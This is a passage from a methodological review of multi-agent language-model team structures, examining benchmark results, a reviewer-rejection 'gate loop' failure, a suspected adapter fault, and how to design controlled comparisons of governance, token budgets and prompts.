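A different structure scores best with each model, and Tang, the best with MiniMax, is the worst with Gemini. This is a crossover interaction, because Tang beats the US federal team by 45.2 points with MiniMax but loses to it by 23.9 points with Gemini.

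The researchers report a gap between the best and worst institution of 57.1 points for MiniMax, 58.6 for Kimi and 60.5 for Gemini. But they measure the MiniMax gap from the single agent, which isn't one of the institutions. Among the seven institutions, MiniMax's gap is 45.2 points. That is still very large, but the difference matters because MiniMax's single-agent score is one of the more doubtful numbers in the table.

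The scores don't support their claim that the two gated structures are more sensitive to the model than any other pattern. Tang's scores span 66.6 points across the three models, but those of Edo, which has no gates, span 75.4. The scores of the US federal team, the other gated structure, span only 38.1 points, less than those of any other structure except the Mongols.

Most of the differences between structures come from how often they score zero on a task. With MiniMax, Tang has no zeros, while the US federal team has 12 and averages about 90% on the other 11 tasks. All eight structures average between 85% and 95% with MiniMax on the tasks where they score above zero. Anything that turns a decent answer into a zero, including a software fault, could therefore greatly affect the comparison.

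### The gate loop

The study's most striking result is a failure that the researchers call the gate loop. In the Tang team it works like this:

1. An agent drafts a proposal.
2. The Menxia agent reads it and approves or rejects it.
3. After an approval, other agents carry out the proposal. After a rejection, it goes back for revision.
4. The cycle repeats until the Menxia approves or the team has used up its 32 steps.

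The cycle ended quickly with MiniMax, and the team averaged 5.9 steps per task, compared with 26.7 with Kimi. On 18 of the 23 tasks, the Kimi team reached the 32-step limit without any approval, after as many as 15 rejections in a row. If drafting and reviewing take one step each, 15 rejections use 30 steps.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. If each new draft had even a one-in-five chance of approval, only about 3.5% of tasks would see 15 straight rejections. The researchers say Kimi could not meet the gate's criteria. But Kimi both wrote and reviewed the drafts, so the drafts may have been bad, the reviewer may have been too strict, or the drafter may have ignored the reviewer's comments. The framework has a plug-in that prevents endless loops by forcing an approval after a set number of rejections, but the researchers either didn't use it here or set the number too high for it to help.

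| Model | Tang score | Single-agent score | Tang steps per task | Tang tokens per task | Single-agent tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88.2% | 31.1% | 5.9 | 92,000 | 9,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.6% | 21.7% | 26.7 | 89,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2% | 63.8% | 5.6 | 235,000 | 241,000 |

The loop certainly wasted tokens, since the Tang team with Kimi used about 22 times as many as the single agent, but it is much less clear that it lowered the score. Kimi working alone, with no gate, also scored zero on 18 tasks and finished a tenth of a point higher. Whatever stopped Kimi from completing those tasks alone could also have led it to write proposals that a sensible reviewer would keep rejecting.

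The loop doesn't explain why Tang did much worse than the single agent with Gemini, either. The team took 5.6 steps per task, slightly fewer than with MiniMax, and still scored zero on 15 tasks. The size of the gap makes this the case that most needs an explanation, but the researchers don't offer a specific one.

They propose gate density, written ρ, as a warning sign for gate loops. It is 0.17 for Tang and 0.56 for the US federal team, which fits one gate in six stages and five in nine. The other institutions have no gates in their main path, so there are only two values to compare, and the loop occurred at the lower one. The US federal team can't loop because its gates end the task instead of sending it back. What happens after a rejection therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of gates.

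Each added gate that can end the task lowers the chance that a proposal gets through. If five reviewers each independently approve 90% of proposals, only 59% pass all five. The researchers attribute the US federal team's 12 zeros with MiniMax to rejections. If they are right, a rejection rate of about one in seven at each gate would have been enough to produce them.

### Results on ClaweBench

| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
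|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han | **49.8** | 55.0 | **25.4** |
| Soviet | 47.1 | **55.5** | 23.6 |
| Mongol | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| US federal | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| Edo | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athens | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

These scores are much closer together. The gap between the best and worst structures is 11.9 points with MiniMax, 8.2 with Kimi and 9.7 with Gemini. The ranking of the models also changes. Kimi had by far the lowest average on PinchBench, at 23.5%, but has the highest here, at 51.0%, while Gemini's average drops from 57.8% to 20.4%.

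In the researchers' table, Qin-Han wins on ClaweBench with both MiniMax and Gemini, which contradicts their claim that the top institution differs across every combination of model and benchmark. With Kimi, it misses first place by half a point. On PinchBench it comes third, second and second, so it never ranks below third on either benchmark. An engineer who used Qin-Han everywhere would score almost as well on ClaweBench as one who chose the best institution for each model, but a good deal worse on PinchBench.

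On ClaweBench, all three pipelines beat the single agent with all three models, by 1.7 to 8.2 points. This is probably the most consistent result in the study, and it suggests a general ranking. The main exception is the US federal team, which comes last with MiniMax and Gemini but third with Kimi.

The researchers suggest that simple tasks benefit from error correction and complex tasks from autonomy. The first claim fits Tang's success with MiniMax, but not its results with the other two models. The second is hard to reconcile with the table, because with two of the three models, Edo, the structure they class as autonomous, does worse than a single agent.

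They also write that the best structure shifts systematically with the model's capability. But the three models rank differently on the two benchmarks, so it isn't obvious which is the most capable.

### Dividing up the variation

The sum introduced earlier, an average plus terms for the structure, the model and so on, can be worked out separately for each benchmark. On PinchBench, the average of all 24 cells is 48.6. MiniMax averages 15.8 above that and Tang 2.9 below it, so the predicted score for Tang with MiniMax, using only these averages, is 61.5. The actual score is 88.2. The remaining 26.7 points come from this particular pairing of structure and model or from chance, and one run per cell isn't enough to separate the two.

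Each term's share of the variation is its sum of squares over all 24 cells divided by the total sum of squares. The table also gives the shares recalculated without the model that differs most from the others.

| Cells | Model | Structure | Interaction plus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench, three models | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| PinchBench without Kimi | 3% | 47% | 49% |
| ClaweBench, three models | 94% | 5% | 1% |
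| ClaweBench without Gemini | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The model's 94% share on ClaweBench mostly reflects Gemini's score of around 20%, compared with around 45% and 51% for the other two models, so it doesn't show that structure hardly matters there. Removing Gemini cuts the model's share almost in half. Nearly all of the model's 51% share on PinchBench likewise comes from Kimi. These shares describe only the three models the researchers chose, and three are far too few for a useful confidence interval on what other models would show.

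An engineer who has already chosen a model can ignore the differences between models and look at whether the remaining variation follows one general ranking of structures. On ClaweBench, the structure accounts for 78% of that variation, so a structure that does well with one model tends to do well with the others. On PinchBench, it accounts for only 25%.

Rank correlations lead to the same conclusion. A rank correlation is 1 if the structures rank in the same order under two models, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average over the three pairs of models is −0.14 on PinchBench and 0.60 on ClaweBench. The rankings for MiniMax and Gemini are almost identical on ClaweBench, with a correlation of 0.97.

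With the model held constant, the correlations between the structures' results on the two benchmarks are 0.05 for MiniMax, −0.10 for Kimi and 0.09 for Gemini. Knowing which structures did well on PinchBench would therefore have barely helped an engineer predict which would do well on ClaweBench, even with the same model.

On PinchBench, the gate loop contributes almost nothing to the interaction between institution and model. Tang's score with Kimi is within about a point of the score predicted from Tang's average and Kimi's average, because nearly every institution scored badly with Kimi. The Mongol team with Kimi departs most from its predicted score, at 34.8 points above it.

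With Kimi left out, Tang and the single agent account for about 90% of the variation that remains after removing the model and structure averages. The other six institutions rank in nearly the same order with MiniMax and Gemini (rank correlation 0.89), and Edo is first and Qin-Han second with both. This suggests that PinchBench may have a fairly stable ranking across models with a few large exceptions, rather than rankings that don't carry over. But this is only a hypothesis for the next experiment, because Tang and the single agent were set aside after the results were known.

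### One run per cell

For PinchBench, we can set a rough upper limit on how much of this is due to chance. A run's score varies most if every task is equally likely to score full marks or zero. With 23 independent tasks, the standard deviation would then be about 10 points. Even then, chance would on average supply only about 10 of the 37 percentage points that the interaction and chance account for together, so something other than ordinary luck separates the cells.

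A crash that gives all later tasks zero, or a provider outage in the middle of a run, can move a score by far more than independent coin tosses would. Repeating each cell on different days would expose most problems of this kind. PinchBench has a setting for repeated runs, which is worth using because public results show that scores can vary between runs. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 83.1% and a best run of 94.7%, although a best run may cover fewer tasks.

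Some of the differences on ClaweBench are small enough that chance could explain them. Ye and colleagues ran each of their tasks three times with single agents and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on their general tasks. If the same holds for ClaweBench, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and teams may well vary more than single agents. Chance could therefore explain Qin-Han's lead over the Soviet team, which is 2.7 points with MiniMax and 1.8 with Gemini, and the Soviet team's 0.5-point lead with Kimi. Qin-Han leads the US federal team by about 10 points or more with MiniMax and Gemini, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

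### Personas, monitors and team sizes

Changing from one institution to another changes several things at once, although the researchers describe the governance structure as the only variable they control. Each agent's persona contains rules of behaviour as well as a character, and the tools can differ from stage to stage. The number of agents also differs, so some teams have more chances to make or catch mistakes.

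If Athens does badly, for example, the cause could be voting, the number of voters, or the decision to give them political biases that have little to do with sorting email. Testing a team of seven neutral voters would separate the effect of the biases from the other two. In Kanamarlapudi and K's design experiment, changing the reviewer's instructions moved a structure from first place to eighth, so prompts could matter here too.

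The monitor raises a similar problem. The researchers name two institutions that use it, Qin-Han and Edo, and these score highest on PinchBench among the six more consistent institutions. Perhaps having an observer that can interrupt helps more than the rest of the structure does, though Edo's poor results on ClaweBench suggest that this isn't the complete explanation. Running Qin-Han once with the monitor and once without it would take little effort, and would show more about why the team works than testing another institution would.

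### A possible fault in the Kimi runs

Kimi scored zero on at least 18 of the 23 PinchBench tasks in six of the eight structures, including the single agent. Kimi K2.5 does much better on the same benchmark elsewhere. OpenClaw Report gave it an average of 80.1% in March 2026, and Kilo, the benchmark's maker, now lists 72.1% on its *MoonshotAI* page, averaged over 39 runs. Kilo's average may mix versions of the benchmark, and Kimi's best run, at 95.1%, covered only 11 tasks. Even so, the average is more than three times the 21.7% in the study.

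MiniMax has a similar gap. Kilo's *MiniMax* page gives M2.5 an average of 68.0% over 30 runs, compared with 31.1% for the study's single agent. Its public scores have been less consistent. SuanNi's *PinchBench Reveals Real‑World Performance of LLMs on OpenClaw Tasks* reports an early leaderboard score of only 35.5%, and by March 2026 Kilo put it at 82.5%.

| Single agent on PinchBench | The study | Early leaderboard | March 2026 | Later average |
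|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 72.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.1% | 35.5% | 82.5% | 68.0% |

So MiniMax had already scored low in the benchmark's own harness, but Kimi had not. Public scores that vary this much are a poor guide to small differences, but the gap for Kimi is at least 50 points in every column.

The harness may well be the cause. PinchBench expects a running copy of OpenClaw, and SocialSystemArena has its own runtime, so connecting them requires a translation step. According to its *pinchbench* documentation, OpenJarvis, another agent framework, converts each tool call into PinchBench's format and replaces its own tool names with the ones the grader expects. A mistake in that step can make a completed task look like an empty one. But a wrong tool name would probably hurt all three models. A fault that mainly affects Kimi is more likely to be in Kimi's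 adapter, which has to send the tools in the right format and read the replies correctly. In the Tang team, an adapter that failed to recognise Kimi's approvals would produce the endless rejections that the researchers describe.

Two further details are consistent with a fault. The first is that Kimi's scores were almost all-or-nothing. In seven of the eight structures, it averaged between 94% and 100% on the few tasks where it did not score zero. The benchmark awards partial credit, and a struggling model should earn plenty of it. However, a model that could manage only the very easiest tasks might also produce this pattern.

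The second is how little text Kimi processed. Alone, it used about 4,000 tokens per task, while Gemini used 241,000. *WildClawBench* (2026) records Kimi making between 9 and 117 tool calls per task in OpenClaw on 17 longer office and coding jobs, and that kind of work is difficult to fit into 4,000 tokens.

Other results are evidence against a fault. Kimi was the best model on ClaweBench, apparently with the same adapter, so the adapter can't be broken in general. The Mongol team also scored 67.3% with Kimi on PinchBench while using only 17,000 tokens per task. If there was a fault, it must not have affected that team, perhaps because its prompts or tools differ, or because the researchers ran it on another day or after a repair. None of this is established. The researchers' own explanation, that Kimi performs badly in most of these structures, is still possible, but it doesn't explain the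 single agent's 18 zeros.

If Kimi alone really scores about 72% on these tasks, none of the seven institutions improves on it, and the Mongol team's apparent gain is actually a small loss. If MiniMax alone scores 68%, Tang's advantage over it shrinks from 57 points to 20, Athens only matches it, and the Soviet, Mongol and US federal teams score lower. These comparisons span two harnesses, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

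The researchers have released their code, which makes the question fairly easy to settle. Someone could run Kimi alone on the 18 failed tasks, once in SocialSystemArena and once in OpenClaw, and compare the transcripts. It would point to the adapter if Kimi wrote tool calls that the software never carried out, or if the Menxia's replies approved a proposal that the log records as rejected. If Kimi gives up or answers badly in both harnesses, the fault lies with the model, and the public scores need explaining instead.

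## Building structures that differ only in their governance

The seven institutions in the last example differed in more than their governance, so nobody can tell which difference produced a given score. An experiment about governance needs teams that differ only in governance. This is hard because giving an agent the power to reject work also changes its instructions, the number of drafts and the cost.

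### What has to stay the same

Roles, tools, models, data, prompts and token budget all need to match.

If a gated chain has a reviewer and the plain chain has none, the gated chain has an extra reader as well as a gate, and either could explain its better results. A fairer plain chain would include the same reviewer but only let it comment. The two teams also need the same tools. If the reviewer can run code and no agent in the other team can, the experiment may mostly measure the value of running code.

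The structure determines which agent writes the final answer, so a hierarchy may beat a flat team simply because its strongest model is at the top. Giving each role the same model in both teams removes most of this problem, though a role can still have more influence in one structure than in the other.

Both teams should also work on the same tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents and teams had different tasks, and the single agents had most of those that need the most tokens. The single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as the teams, but this doesn't show that teamwork saves tokens.

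### Token budgets

A team calls the model more often than a single agent does, and extra calls can raise a score without any teamwork. For example, one agent can answer a question five times and submit its most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to see how often this matters. In 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one agent making one attempt, the study also reported a baseline that sampled several answers. In 53 of them, the team was no longer ahead when compared with that baseline. Most of those 53 teams' leads over the single attempt were small enough to be chance, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion doesn't describe the whole literature. Still, a single attempt by a single agent is too weak a baseline.

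It is also easy to underestimate what a team uses. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls, but from the second round on, each agent also reads the other four agents' latest messages. For K agents and T rounds, the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the fraction of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 35 independent answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate of this size cost about as much as 22, so a baseline of five answers would have had less than a quarter of the debate's budget.

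A comparison can show that one structure is better than another without matching their token budgets exactly, as long as the structure that did worse used at least as many tokens. Extra tokens then can't explain the better result.

The number of tokens a model uses may differ from the number the experimenter allows. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens, the text a model produces before its answer. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat the best team, except at the smallest allowance. But Gemini models working alone produced much less visible thinking than they were allowed, while teams produced more from the same allowance because they split it over several calls.

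Some structures use extra compute because of how they are governed, as when a manager rejects a draft and the writer has to produce another. An engineer choosing a structure to deploy should allow this and report the extra compute. To explain why a structure does better, the engineer also needs to compare it with one that uses the same amount of compute, such as a flat team whose writer produces a second draft even though no one rejected the first.

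### Identical prompts or tuned prompts

Using identical prompts makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the structure. However, instructions written for a chain may suit a debate badly, so the debate may lose because of its prompt. Tuning the prompts for each structure avoids this, but the result then also depends on how much effort and skill went into the tuning.

Even the position of an instruction can affect an agent's score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, told coding agents to run their work, inspect the output and fix any faults. They put this instruction either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to repair, the instruction raised the average score across seven models by 3.9 percentage points when it was in the system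 prompt and lowered it by 1.1 points when it was in the user's request. This 5-point difference is as large as many published differences between structures.

A tuned prompt may also help one model and hurt another. Tran and Kiela wrote a version of the single-agent prompt that asked for possible interpretations of the question before the answer. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of linked questions, with a budget of 500 thinking tokens, this prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 39.1% to 42.3% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 25.0% to 21.3%. If only one structure had used it, that structure would have seemed to suit Gemini better than Qwen.

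It is probably best to compare the structures twice. In the first comparison, all the structures use the same prompts except for the sentences about authority. In the second, each structure's prompts are tuned with the same number of attempts, on tasks that don't count towards the result. If the structures rank in the same order both times, the prompts are unlikely to explain the ranking. If a structure wins only with tuned prompts, the claim should be about that structure together with its prompts.

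### An experiment that changes one authority link

The laptop experiment by Agachan and colleagues comes closest to changing governance alone. For each laptop, the flat and hierarchical teams used the same random assignment of models to roles, and their workers had the same prompts, tools and data. Each of the 43 laptops gave one pair of reports, for a total of 86 runs.

| Measure | Flat | Hierarchical | Effect size d | p |
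|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 | 0.42 | 0.009 |
| Strategic depth, part of Utility | 4.70 | 4.56 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Writing Clarity (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.36 | 0.34 | 0.030 |
| Conciseness, part of Writing Clarity | 4.18 | 3.98 | 0.44 | 0.007 |
| Tokens per report | 49,370 | 74,781 | | |
| Seconds per report | 210 | 282 | | |

The effect size d is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The flat reports scored about 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale for both Utility and Writing Clarity. This lead is small, but it didn't come from using more tokens, since the hierarchy used 51.5% more than the flat team.

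Agachan and colleagues trace the gap to revision, because the hierarchical Writer's extra hedging appeared only after its first draft. Those first drafts were also indistinguishable from the flat reports in length and range of vocabulary. Within the hierarchical runs, Writing Clarity was 0.14 points lower for each time the Manager sent work back. The difference is about half as large if three runs are excluded in which the Manager asked for a third revision and the software refused. Clarity may also have been lower in runs with more revisions because the Manager sent back weaker drafts. Nobody graded the first drafts, so the evidence that they were as good as the flat reports is indirect.

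The experiment also changed more than authority. The flat Manager reviews only the latest output, not the whole blackboard, and can't choose who works next. More importantly, the flat Writer writes only one draft, because the run ends after the Critic's review. In the hierarchical team, all 31 second drafts came after the Critic had reviewed the first. If the Critic had marked a claim as unverified, adding "may" to it would be a sensible correction. The experiment therefore compares a revision that was ordered after criticism with no revision at all, so it can't show whether the order, the criticism or the second attempt caused the harm.

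Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, describe a way to separate these. They save each agent's first answer, then have the agent revise it under several conditions, including one with no message. They tested Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions, using pairs of agents in which only one had the right answer. With no message, agents corrected 7% of wrong answers and kept 98% of right ones. When they could read the other agent's full reasoning, they corrected 80% but kept only 42%. Estimated accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, from 70.3% with no message to 70.9% with the full reasoning. A test of authority could use the same method, with the Writer revising the same saved draft after no message, a comment or an order.

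Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages in a debate with messages about other questions. With Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the real debate scored 56.7% and the one with irrelevant messages scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages added only 1.7 percentage points in this test.

The grading of the laptop reports is another weakness. The five models that graded the reports also wrote them, and their grades agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.08 and 0.17 for Writing Clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for Utility. The Utility result is safer, because all five graders preferred the flat reports and the result holds when any one of them is removed. For Writing Clarity, removing any one of three of the graders raises the p-value above 0.05.

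Many scores were also close to the maximum. On actionability, which is part of Utility, 98% of reports scored at least 4.9. In a stricter check of technical specifications, 85 of the 86 reports stated every one correctly, so a Manager had almost nothing to fix there.

In 11 of the 43 pairs, the Manager never sent anything back, so both teams went through much the same steps. In these pairs, the hierarchical reports scored 0.09 points higher on Utility, about the size of the flat team's overall lead. With so few pairs, this may well be chance, and the Manager's decisions determined which pairs were in this group. But the result gives a rough idea of how easily a difference of 0.09 can arise.

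### Why other comparisons disagree

Wang and colleagues found that their company-style hierarchy beat a flat team in seven of nine cells. The table gives the flat team's score first and the hierarchy's second.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (linked questions) | 50.3 / 69.0 | 48.4 / 57.6 | 14.6 / 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 28.8 / 63.4 | 31.1 / 63.1 | 28.2 / 44.8 |
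| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 62.5 / 64.8 | 69.0 / 59.5 | 37.4 / 34.0 |

The hierarchy used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team, so its lead can't come from using more tokens. But the two teams differ in many other ways. In the flat team, seven agents work as peers for up to three rounds. The hierarchy decides how many agents a task needs, picks workers with particular skills and has a separate final layer that fits the answer to the benchmark's format. The scores on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 are based on matching words, so a team that gives short answers in the right format will score higher even if it reasons no better.

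With GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy also abstained on 37% of the SQuAD questions that have no answer, while the flat team never abstained on them. If half the questions in the sample had no answer, this difference would account for about 18 points of the hierarchy's 32-point lead. Instructing the flat team to abstain when the passage gives no answer might close much of the gap.

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found the opposite. It tested four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: two on commonsense, one on social situations and one on implicit hate speech. Flat teams scored higher than hierarchies in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. With Llama on StrategyQA, for example, the flat team scored 67% and the hierarchy 51%.

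Here too, the structures differ in more than authority. The flat teams decide by majority vote, while in the hierarchy a leader reads the others' answers and can overrule all of them. Voting over several answers often raises accuracy even when the agents never communicate, so the vote may explain some of the flat teams' lead. This could be tested by having the hierarchy end with a vote too.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent. Its accuracy table puts flat teams 9.5 points ahead on average on Social IQa, the benchmark about social situations, but the table of significance tests gives a difference of only 0.9. On implicit hate speech, the tables even differ on whether flat teams are ahead. Both tables show flat teams clearly ahead on the two commonsense benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, so those results are more trustworthy.

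### Does authority help when the manager can check the answer?

Agachan and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because authority helps when the manager can verify the work but does harm when the manager can only give an opinion. They point out that the hierarchy did better on reading comprehension, where answers are short and checkable, while flat teams did better on open-ended reports and social reasoning.

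The results of Muralidharan and colleagues fit this explanation less well than they first seem to. All four of their tasks have answer keys, and the flat teams' advantage is most reliable on commonsense questions, not social ones. But only the researchers had the answer keys. The leader was another small model with no tools, so it couldn't check much. The explanation can therefore still hold if it is about what the leader can check during the task, not whether the benchmark has right answers.

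Wang and colleagues' results fit this version moderately well. A reviewer can check a SQuAD answer by looking for it in the passage, but it has to redo the reasoning to check a conclusion about a MuSR story. On MuSR, the hierarchy lost with two of the three models. However, this explanation came after the results, so it needs a separate test.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to one. They added a separate critic to coding agents and let it run its own checks before the agent revised its work. Across four versions of the critic, average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Cost rose by at most 25%. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a business agent, where a program that recomputes results supplied evidence from outside the model. It also suggests that a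 model judges its own work less well than a separate observer does.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' designs helped without a critic, which complicates the explanation. The harness rejects the agent's finished work without checking it and tells the agent to continue. This raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by 4.1 to 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but cost about 50% to 75% more than the baseline. After a rejection, a coding agent can run its program again and find out what is wrong, while the laptop Writer had no tools and could only reword its draft. Perhaps either the manager or the worker can do the checking, as long as the revision uses new evidence.

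None of these experiments varied only the ability to check. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks in four versions, with and without the power to reject and with and without a checking tool. If the explanation is right, the power to reject should raise scores with the tool, and have no effect or lower them without it.

### Accountability that matters only through the final answer

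In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of one team using their framework, IMACS, which can tag one agent as "accountable" for the result. They put the tag on the Chair, on the Critic or on nobody, and kept the roles and models the same. This is an even smaller change than altering a manager's authority.

When these teams vote or debate, the software never reads the tag, so the three versions differ only in name. They are placebo variants, and any difference between their scores is due to chance. In a single run on 10 mathematics problems, their scores still differed by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two problems, but a researcher who had run each version once could easily have mistaken it for an effect of accountability. Averaged over three repeats, the scores were within 0.04 of each other.

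The tag does matter in a method called Blender, where the accountable agent writes the final answer. Moving the tag from the Chair to the Critic means that a DeepSeek model writes the answer instead of GLM-5.2. In another method, Mixture-of-Agents, the Chair writes the final answer wherever the tag is. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted that the tag would affect Blender but not Mixture-of-Agents, and tested this on 10 HotpotQA questions with three repeats.

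| Accountable agent | Blender | Mixture-of-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Critic | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Nobody | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With Blender, the Critic version beat the Chair version by 0.08 on average, less than the typical gap of 0.13 between the best and worst placebo variants of Mixture-of-Agents within one repeat. The consistency of the result is better evidence than its size. The Critic version won all three repeats, and all three repeats of a second set of runs, where it averaged 0.48 against 0.34. If each repeat were a coin toss, the same version would win all six about once in 32 tries. This reasonably supports the prediction, though 10 questions per run is very few.

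Chen and colleagues report that the better placement changed when they assigned other models to the roles. The samples are small, so this could be chance, but their explanation also predicts it. The tag works only by determining which model writes the final answer, so its effect should depend on which models hold the two roles. The result depends more on how the models divide the work than on accountability itself.

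How well each model did alone didn't predict the better placement, either. On HotpotQA, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek alone (0.53 and 0.50), but the team did better with DeepSeek as the final writer. Neither version of the team beat either model working alone.

### A checklist for building the structures

1. For each structure, write down who proposes, reviews, decides and executes, and who can send work back. Change only one of these at a time.
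2. Give every structure the same roles and tools. If one has a reviewer with the power to reject, keep that reviewer in the others and let it only comment.
3. Compare the final prompts line by line, as the model receives them. Only the sentences about authority should differ, and they should be in the same position.
4. If you also tune the prompts, give each structure the same number of attempts on separate tasks, and report the results with and without tuning.
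5. Use the same model in the same role in each pair of runs, and repeat the comparison with other assignments. Record which model writes the final answer.
6. Use the same tasks and starting files, and let agents in the same role see the same parts of the record.
7. Produce the final answer in the same way. If one structure ends with a vote and another with a leader's decision, add a version of one that ends like the other.
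8. Log the tokens, calls, time and money that each run actually uses. Include a single agent that samples several answers and uses at least as many tokens as the most expensive team.
9. If a structure causes revisions, save and grade the first drafts. Then have the same agent revise them after no message, after a comment and after an order.
10. Add at least one placebo variant, such as a copy of a structure with a different tag that the software never reads and that never appears in a prompt. Run it as often as the real structures. If two real structures differ by no more than the placebo variants do, treat the difference as chance until more runs show otherwise.

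## Choosing tasks: the evidence that the task changes the winner

Testing whether the winner changes with the task requires running the same structures on several benchmarks that differ in ways likely to matter. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt so far. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 cells. A later version covered 260, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 under the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

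### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of three-worker team: independent agents whose outputs an aggregator joined without comparing them, workers under a central coordinator that could run up to five rounds of work, peers that debated for three rounds, and a hybrid. Every structure used the same tools and task prompts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supplied three of the nine models, and newer models have since overtaken them all. One Claude model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, so the study covered 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark instead of 270.

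The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions about companies) | 5 | 34.9 | 63.1 (coordinator) | 55 (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9 | 66.4 (peer) | 56 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across web pages) | 3 | 31.8 | 34.7 (peer) | 21 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 7 | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
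| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (coordinator) |
| Plancraft (making items in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

Four different structures come first somewhere in this table, but some of the wins are very thin. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per cell, which gives each score an interval of about 20 points either way. GPT-5 alone solved 65% of its SWE-bench tasks, for example, and the plausible range runs from 45% to 85%. Averaging over models helps, but the independent team's lead on Terminal-Bench still comes down to one extra solved task in 180 attempts. (Those averages include a ninth model, Gemini 3 Flash, although the text counts eight.)

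A coordinator raises the score by 28 points on Finance Agent and lowers it by 29 points on Plancraft. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

These two benchmarks also account for most of the regret. If all six benchmarks are equally common, using a single agent for everything scores 5.9 points lower on average than using the best structure for each, and using peer discussion for everything scores 5.2 points lower. Using a coordinator for Finance Agent and a single agent for the rest would reduce the gap to 1.2 points. An engineer who could recognise only the kind of task that Finance Agent represents would therefore get most of the available gain.

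The variation between structures shows the same pattern. With the hybrid team left out and each benchmark's average subtracted, one general ranking of the structures accounts for only about 16% of the remaining variation. Without Finance Agent and Plancraft, it accounts for 47%.

### Why a coordinator helped with finance and hurt in Minecraft

Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to explain the contrast. In one Plancraft task, a single agent has to make a diorite wall. It looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moves the blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. Each step depends on the one before.

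The coordinator team splits this job between three workers. One researches the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step. Another checks the inventory, which every agent can already see. The third does the crafting, which is the only necessary part. The team spends most of its effort assigning work and reporting back.

In a finance task, the single agent searches the web for merger news and gets superficial results. It then searches EDGAR, the US database of company filings, in little depth, and spends its next five turns on one search after another. In the coordinator team, one worker covers news and regulation, another covers company filings, and a third covers the effect on operations. The workers don't have to wait for each other, and the coordinator combines their three reports, which contain different facts.

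This is a sensible explanation, but two excerpts can only illustrate it. The finance teams were also allowed more steps. A single agent could take at most ten, while the coordinator's three workers could take three each in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and coordinator teams 27.7.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the match as approximate. Kim and colleagues' other figures suggest that it was quite loose. Single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as coordinator teams but almost the same overall success rate, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

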